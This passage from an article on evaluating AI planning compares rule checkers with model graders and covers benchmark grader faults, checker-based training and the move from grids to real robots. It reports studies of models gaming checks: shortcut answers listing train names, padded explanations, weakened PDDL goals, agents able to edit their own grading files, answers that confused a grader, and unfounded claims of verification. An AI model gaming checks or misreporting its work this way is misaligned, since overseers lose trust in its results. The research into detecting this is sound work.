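The same puzzle became learnable when researchers wrote its rules differently. They replaced the single action for a corner light with eight, one for each on-off combination of the light and its two neighbours. Every effect then changed something, and the network checked longer plans almost perfectly. How a tester writes the rules can therefore matter as much as the puzzle itself. Many standard problems are already in the easier form. For 70% of the domains in the learning track of the 2023 planning competition, the official generators produce only well-formed problems.

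These networks had to give a verdict immediately. A reasoning model can write down the state after each action, as in Bohnet and colleagues' prompt, so it only has to get one step right at a time. The theory therefore applies more to models that give quick verdicts than to models that work through a plan.

### Faults that open grading tends to miss

A fluent plan can contain a single fatal error that a reader has no reason to look for. The plan validator VAL checks every action the same way, but a person checking action 300 would first have to keep track of the state through the previous 299 actions.

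Grading also depends on what the grader gets to read. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, graded the same 400 customer service cases with coded rules and with language models. The cases were records of completed work instead of plans, but the faults were similar, such as taking an action before its precondition was met. A script handled 100 cases correctly, and the other 300 each contained one planted fault.

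| Grader | Faulty cases passed | Correct cases failed |
|---|---|---|
| Coded rules | 33% | 0% |
| Model with 14 billion parameters, reads only the request and the final reply | 39% | 33% |
| Same model, reads and checks every step | 14% | 0% |
| Model with 8 billion parameters, reads and checks every step | 1% | 100% |

In one type of faulty case, the agent refunded a customer without first checking whether the customer was eligible. The final reply was identical to the one in the correct case, so nobody could find the fault by reading it. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged in this way. When the 14-billion-parameter model saw only the request and the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty cases, but it flagged the matching correct cases just as often. When it read every step and had instructions to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults without a false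 alarm.

This test also shows that a model's verdicts can change when only the software that runs it is updated. After an update, the same model and prompt flagged only 20% to 26% of the same cases with unchanged replies.

A model can also make unfounded claims, such as "I have verified that no two robots collide" when it has verified nothing. A route checker tests only the routes, but an open grader may take the sentence as evidence of care. Mohammadi's planted faults included four promises to the customer that had no basis in the case. Even the grader that checked every step flagged only one of them every time, and it flagged the other three only once in 42 cases.

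Checklists can even reward such claims. PlanningBench's general requirements include stating whether the plan has any conflicts, and the checklist for the factory problem requires an explicit statement that there is no delay. A model can meet both requirements by adding a sentence, so they are useful only if the grader also checks whether the statement is true.

Style can also influence a grader. Mohammadi cites earlier studies in which model graders favoured longer answers and their own writing. Neither preference affects a rule check, because VAL gives no credit for length or good writing.

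### Qualities that rules don't capture

Coded rules also miss errors. Mohammadi's rules passed all 50 cases with an invented promise, because they never examined the text of the reply. They also missed all 50 cases in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. An extra rule about the sequence of steps caught all of these repeated lookups, but it also flagged 27 of 47 cases from a real agent that the original rules had passed. The agent may have handled some of those cases well using a different sequence.

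*Trip+* (2026) first checks travel plans with rules, then has a language model simulate the traveller minute by minute. The model rates each trip on measures such as tiredness, time pressure, exposure to bad weather and fit with the traveller's tastes. The study found that feasible plans often scored poorly on these measures. The model's tiredness ratings are only estimates, but a checker that tests opening hours and prices doesn't measure tiredness at all.

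Explanations are also hard to check with rules. A program could test whether an explanation is present, but a reader has to judge whether it makes sense. Someone approving a hospital roster may want to know why one nurse has three night shifts, and a list of shifts doesn't show that. In PlanningBench, missing explanations or comparisons accounted for about 5% to 11% of failures.

The most serious gap in rule checks is that they miss hazards nobody thought of when writing the rules. If a PDDL problem has no facts about heat, VAL will accept a plan in which a robot leaves a can of solvent next to a heater. A chemist would object, and a model grader might too, but there is little evidence of how reliably model graders catch such hazards. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) compared model graders with people on eight qualities of a plan. Their ratings matched exactly in at least 60% of cases for every quality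 except physical plausibility and effectiveness, which are among the most important for spotting a dangerous or useless plan.

Testers can combine rule checks with grading by a model. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a plan for a group trip is valid only if it passes nine coded checks, including that a hotel is booked for every night and that visits take place during opening hours. A model rates the conversation with the travellers on five qualities and must quote the passages that support each rating. The benchmark scores the plan and the conversation separately, so a good conversation can't make up for an invalid plan.

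Open grading can also improve the rules. If several reviewers complain about 20-minute transfers between flights, the tester can add a minimum transfer time to the checker so that nobody has to look for this fault by hand again.

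## What a passed check leaves open

A checker accepts a plan when it finds no violation of the rules it tests, but the plan can still be wrong or useless. The checker may not enforce the rules as written, the model may have passed the check without doing the intended task, or the rules may leave out something that matters in practice. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. For example, a bug-free route checker will still accept plans that only work for robots that can turn instantly if its rules leave out turning time.

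### Faulty graders in published tests

An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the test of customer service agents that introduced pass^k, while an agent based on GPT-4o passes 35%. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that in the tasks that the do-nothing agent passes, a customer asks for something the airline doesn't allow, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, but the grader checks only that the booking records haven't changed, so an agent that never replies also passes. Running an empty plan as a baseline would have exposed the problem.

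Zhu and colleagues audited ten popular tests of agents. Seven had graders that could give wrong verdicts, and seven included tasks that had shortcuts or were impossible. The table shows four examples.

| Test | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as a correct refusal | 38 points too high |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape | About 31 points too high |
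| SWE-Lancer, paid software jobs | Agents can change the files that grade them | 100% is possible without solving any task |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for a leading agent |

Planning problems with a stored map avoid OSWorld's fault because the map never changes, but their answer keys can still be wrong. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes errors in Natural Plan, Google's set of scheduling and travel problems. Some of the calendar problems have several valid solutions, but the key lists only one. In the travel problems, the key counts a travel day as a day in both cities, and GPT-5 lost points because it counted the day only for the city of departure. A rule checker would accept every valid meeting time, but the prompt would still have to explain how to count travel days.

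Even a checker with a proof of correctness depends on someone's reading of the rules. In PDDL, an object can have the type "either a truck or a boat". If an action needs "either a truck or a train", it is unclear whether this object qualifies. In *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) built a verified checker for plans whose actions take time. Their checker extends earlier work that accepts an object only if each of its possible types fits, so this object is rejected because it might be a boat. Another program could correctly implement the looser reading and accept it. Abdulaziz and Koller also wrote a simpler definition of a valid plan and proved it equivalent to the original, which makes it easier for people to judge whether the definition is right.

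A comparison between solvers can be wrong even if all their plans are valid. Tan and colleagues, whose re-evaluation of MAPF solvers found no clear advantage for machine learning, traced several faulty baseline figures. Yan and Wu (2024) reported a baseline result from a map with 20% of its cells blocked as the result for a map with 10% blocked. Huang and colleagues (2022) reported much longer delays for the hand-written rules than the study that introduced those rules did, and Phan and colleagues (2024) copied the figures from Huang and colleagues.

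The studies also used different methods to replan routes, and the better method depends on the map. With 300 agents on a small map, priority-based search left 15% less total delay after a minute than the simpler prioritised planning. With 350 agents on a map of Paris, priority-based search left more than four times as much delay as prioritised planning. A route checker can't detect any of these errors because they are in the comparison, not the plans.

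### Training on a checker's verdict

Developers also use checkers to train models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. RLVR is now the dominant way to improve models' reasoning. It suits planning well because a program can check millions of plans with very little computation.

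The procedure gives a plan that exploits a loophole the same reward as a real solution, because both pass the check. In the corridor example, a model trained with a checker that lacks the swap rule would earn full reward for any of the 76 plans in which the agents swap cells.

Training can also lead a model to replace real planning with a trick that exploits a loophole in the checker. Suppose a model plans properly in 999 of 1,000 attempts and finds a valid plan in 30% of them. In the remaining attempt, it uses a trick that always passes but never gives a valid plan. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies a strategy's weight by e raised to the power of its acceptance rate. The trick's weight relative to real planning then grows by a factor of e⁰·⁷, or about 2, per round. After ten rounds, the model uses the trick in 52% of attempts. The checker accepts 67% of plans, up from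 30%, but the share of valid plans has fallen from 30% to 14%.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a puzzle about eastbound and westbound trains. The model gets a list of trains and has to state a rule that separates the two groups, such as "trains with a red car go east". A simple checker applies the answer to the listed trains and compares the resulting directions with the given ones. Some models passed by naming individual trains instead of giving a rule. To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answer again. Renaming makes answers that list names fail without affecting real rules.

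The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, all trained with RLVR, gave such shortcut answers, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which Helff and colleagues class as models without RLVR, never did. The models gave 40 shortcut answers on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini gave none at its lowest reasoning setting and 84 at its highest. The models with and without RLVR differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't show that RLVR is the cause. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one model that differed only in the checker. The gap between scores before and after renaming the trains kept growing with the simple checker, but stayed close to zero with a checker that renamed the trains itself.

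The damage a flawed checker does is usually hard to measure, because nobody knows the true score of every answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a task where a program can calculate the true score. A small model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. With only 124,416 possible situations, the program could work out exactly which facts mattered in each one. The researchers then trained the model with various flawed checkers and tracked its true score as it trained.

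One flawed checker tested whether the facts in an explanation were enough to justify the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, and in one late example it cited eight facts when only three mattered. Its score from the flawed checker reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With an exact checker, the true score rose to an average of 0.871. In ten repetitions with other models and settings, the flawed checker always did some damage, though the amount varied a lot.

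Another checker tested only whether the model named the right decision. Nearly every answer passed, so the model learned nothing from 137 of 150 training steps. The training method compares answers to the same problem and can't improve the model when they all get the same reward. This would also happen with planning problems so hard that every attempt fails.

Models can also exploit loopholes in graders that are themselves language models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini graded answers against checklists during training, and a panel of reference graders checked its verdicts. Among the medical requirements for which the model being trained newly earned credit, the share that the panel judged unmet rose from 39% to 65%. For science, it rose from 63% to 75%.

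### Solvable versions of the wrong problem

The most natural way for a model to exploit a planning check is to change the problem. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate English planning tasks into PDDL. One version of the training rewarded the model only for writing a problem that the planner Fast Downward could solve.

The trained version produced solvable problems for 39.8% of the tasks, but only 25.6% were both solvable and faithful to the original. For the same base model without the training, the figures were 34.8% and 27.1%. The training therefore increased the share of solvable problems without increasing the share that were also faithful. The most common fault was a weakened goal, as when a delivery problem leaves out one of the packages.

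Zhang and colleagues got much better results when they also trained the same model to score its translations and repair those that failed. It then solved 70.8% of the tasks, and 66.3% were faithful. They argue that sharing one network between these roles leaves less room for shortcuts. It is still surprising that the scoring helps so much with faithfulness, since it is also trained only on whether the planner succeeds.

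### Finding and closing loopholes

Finding a loophole takes the least work before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) ran deliberately faulty checkers and stricter ones on the same wrong answers and looked for cases where they disagreed. One faulty checker accepted about 55% of the wrong short programs. Checking only returned values, not printed text, reduced this to 26%, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero.

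Stricter checking can also reject good answers. In a test of two existing maths checkers, the stricter one accepted none of the ten wrong answers that the other accepted, but it could read only 76% of the replies, compared with 90% for the other. A third checker, for structured data, accepted no wrong answers, but only because it couldn't read any of the replies. A low false-accept rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of replies the checker could read and the share of correct answers it accepted.

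The number of errors a checker makes is not enough to predict the damage they cause. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), two repairs that removed equally many errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. Exploitation increased when the same loophole worked more widely. In a route test, it would therefore make sense to fix a missing swap rule, which affects nearly every crowded map, before a bug that appears on one unusual map. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict what kind of failure a checker would cause from how often it preferred the worse of two answers, whether it tended to score too high, and how often its reward reached the maximum in a short trial.

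During training, a hidden second checker that doesn't affect the reward can reveal loopholes that the first one misses. If the training score rises and the hidden score doesn't, something is wrong. Testers can also use these audits to correct the training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports that doing so reversed the trend in a language model whose reward was rising while its correctness fell. But a checker that influences training is no longer independent, so the final test needs a different one.

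People should also review plans that passed, because any that exploit a loophole in the check will be among them. If a reviewer finds no faults in 100 randomly chosen passed plans, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of faulty ones runs from 0% to 3.7%. Strange patterns, such as a model solving only the hardest problems, deserve a closer look. *Gaia2* (2026), a test of agents, reports that an agent learned during training to write answers that confused the model grading it, and that adding a check on style fixed this.

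### Valid plans only in familiar domains

A model can write valid plans without having learned to plan in general. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 40,000 PDDL problems and plans from ten domains. It solved 82.9% of new problems from the same domains, but none of 500 problems from two domains that were not in the training data. Using VAL's result as the reward made training faster but did not help with the unfamiliar domains.

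During training, a valid plan earned 1 point, a plan with only legal actions that missed the goal earned 0.1, and a plan with an illegal action lost 0.1. An empty plan contains no illegal actions, so it earns 0.1. That is more than a real attempt earns on average if the attempt has less than an 18% chance of success and otherwise fails with an illegal action. This weakness in the reward probably did no harm here, because training began with a model that could already write well-formed plans.

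Training by Zhao and colleagues transferred better. It improved a larger model's travel plans and also made the model better at following instructions in general. They found that training was more stable on problems with a clearly defined best solution than on problems with many acceptable answers. One small model's failure shows that a high score on new problems from familiar domains is not enough to establish general planning skills, but checker-based training may still be able to teach them.

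### From the grid to real robots

In a grid plan, changing direction takes no time. *Analyzing Planner Design Trade-Offs for MAPF Under ADG-Based Realistic Execution* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested grid plans in a physics simulator with more realistic robots. The cells are one metre wide, and the robots drive at up to 0.5 metres per second, turn at 30 degrees per second, and accelerate or brake at up to 0.4 metres per second squared.

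Suppose two of these robots follow the five-step plan for the corridor with the side bay, each at its own pace. Robot A drives one cell, stops in (1,0) after 3.25 seconds, and spends three seconds turning towards the bay. Robot B drives straight ahead and hits A after about four seconds. The route checker accepts this plan because its rules allow one robot to follow another.

Yan and colleagues' simulator includes software that prevents such collisions by enforcing the order in which robots use each cell. Robot B would wait until robot A had left the cell, so the plan would take longer than it does on the grid.

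Grid measures can also rank plans wrongly. If a robot must go five cells right and five cells up on an empty grid, every shortest route has ten moves, so they all rank equally. But with Yan and colleagues' robots, a route with one corner takes about 25 seconds and a staircase with nine corners takes about 60, because the robot must stop and turn at every corner.

In the simulations, plans with a lower sum of costs usually took less time to execute, but plans with the same sum could take noticeably different times. Predictions of the average execution time from the sum of costs alone were off by 17.8% on average. Also using the number of turns reduced the error to 7%.

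Imperfect plans based on more realistic movement were faster than optimal grid plans. Accounting for turns cut average execution time by 27–33%, and including speed and acceleration cut it by a further 17–20%. However, accounting for turns also reduced the number of robots the planner could handle by up to 40%. Planning extra time for delays did not help, and it made results worse on crowded maps.

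The simulator is also limited because its robots are round and only 35 centimetres wide, so they fit easily into their cells. A square robot 90 centimetres wide would also fit while driving straight, but its corners would reach into neighbouring cells when it turned, because its diagonal is about 127 centimetres.

Nagai and Okumura (2026), in *From Gridworlds to Warehouses*, put some of these conditions into the grid rules. Robots need several time steps to turn, can't stop abruptly, and must not enter a cell that another robot has just left. On the ordinary grid, the solver PIBT can plan for hundreds of agents within a second. Under the new rules, its success rate was 76% with 5 robots, 20% with 10 and 0% with 20. PIBT relies on robots moving out of each other's way, but under these rules a robot can't move sideways without turning first. A version of PIBT that planned six steps ahead solved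 every instance with up to 20 robots.

These rules are still exact, so a program can check whether a plan follows them. A test of language models could adopt them by adding each robot's direction and speed to the state, although this would make the prompt and the plans longer. Without such a test, there is little reason to assume that a model's success on the ordinary grid would carry over better than PIBT's did.

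### Which claims a pass supports

Simple tests are still worth running because the tester controls the difficulty and the verdict is clear. In a real warehouse, by contrast, a robot could be late because of a bad plan, a slipping wheel or a lost radio signal. Grid results are also relevant to practice, since the sum of costs predicted execution time better than any other single measure Yan and colleagues tried.

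A good test can support a narrow claim, such as "the model wrote valid routes for eight agents on 80% of 100 new maps under these rules", but broader claims need further evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This plan obeys the stated rules | A pass from a checker that testers have tried on both valid and broken plans |
| The model usually solves problems of this kind | Results on many new instances, with a confidence interval |
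| Training improved the model's planning | Higher scores from a checker that played no part in training |
| The model can plan in unfamiliar domains | Valid plans in domains that were not in its training data |
| The plan does what the user asked | A comparison of the formal problem with the original request |
| The plan works for real robots | Runs in a realistic simulator and then with the robots themselves |
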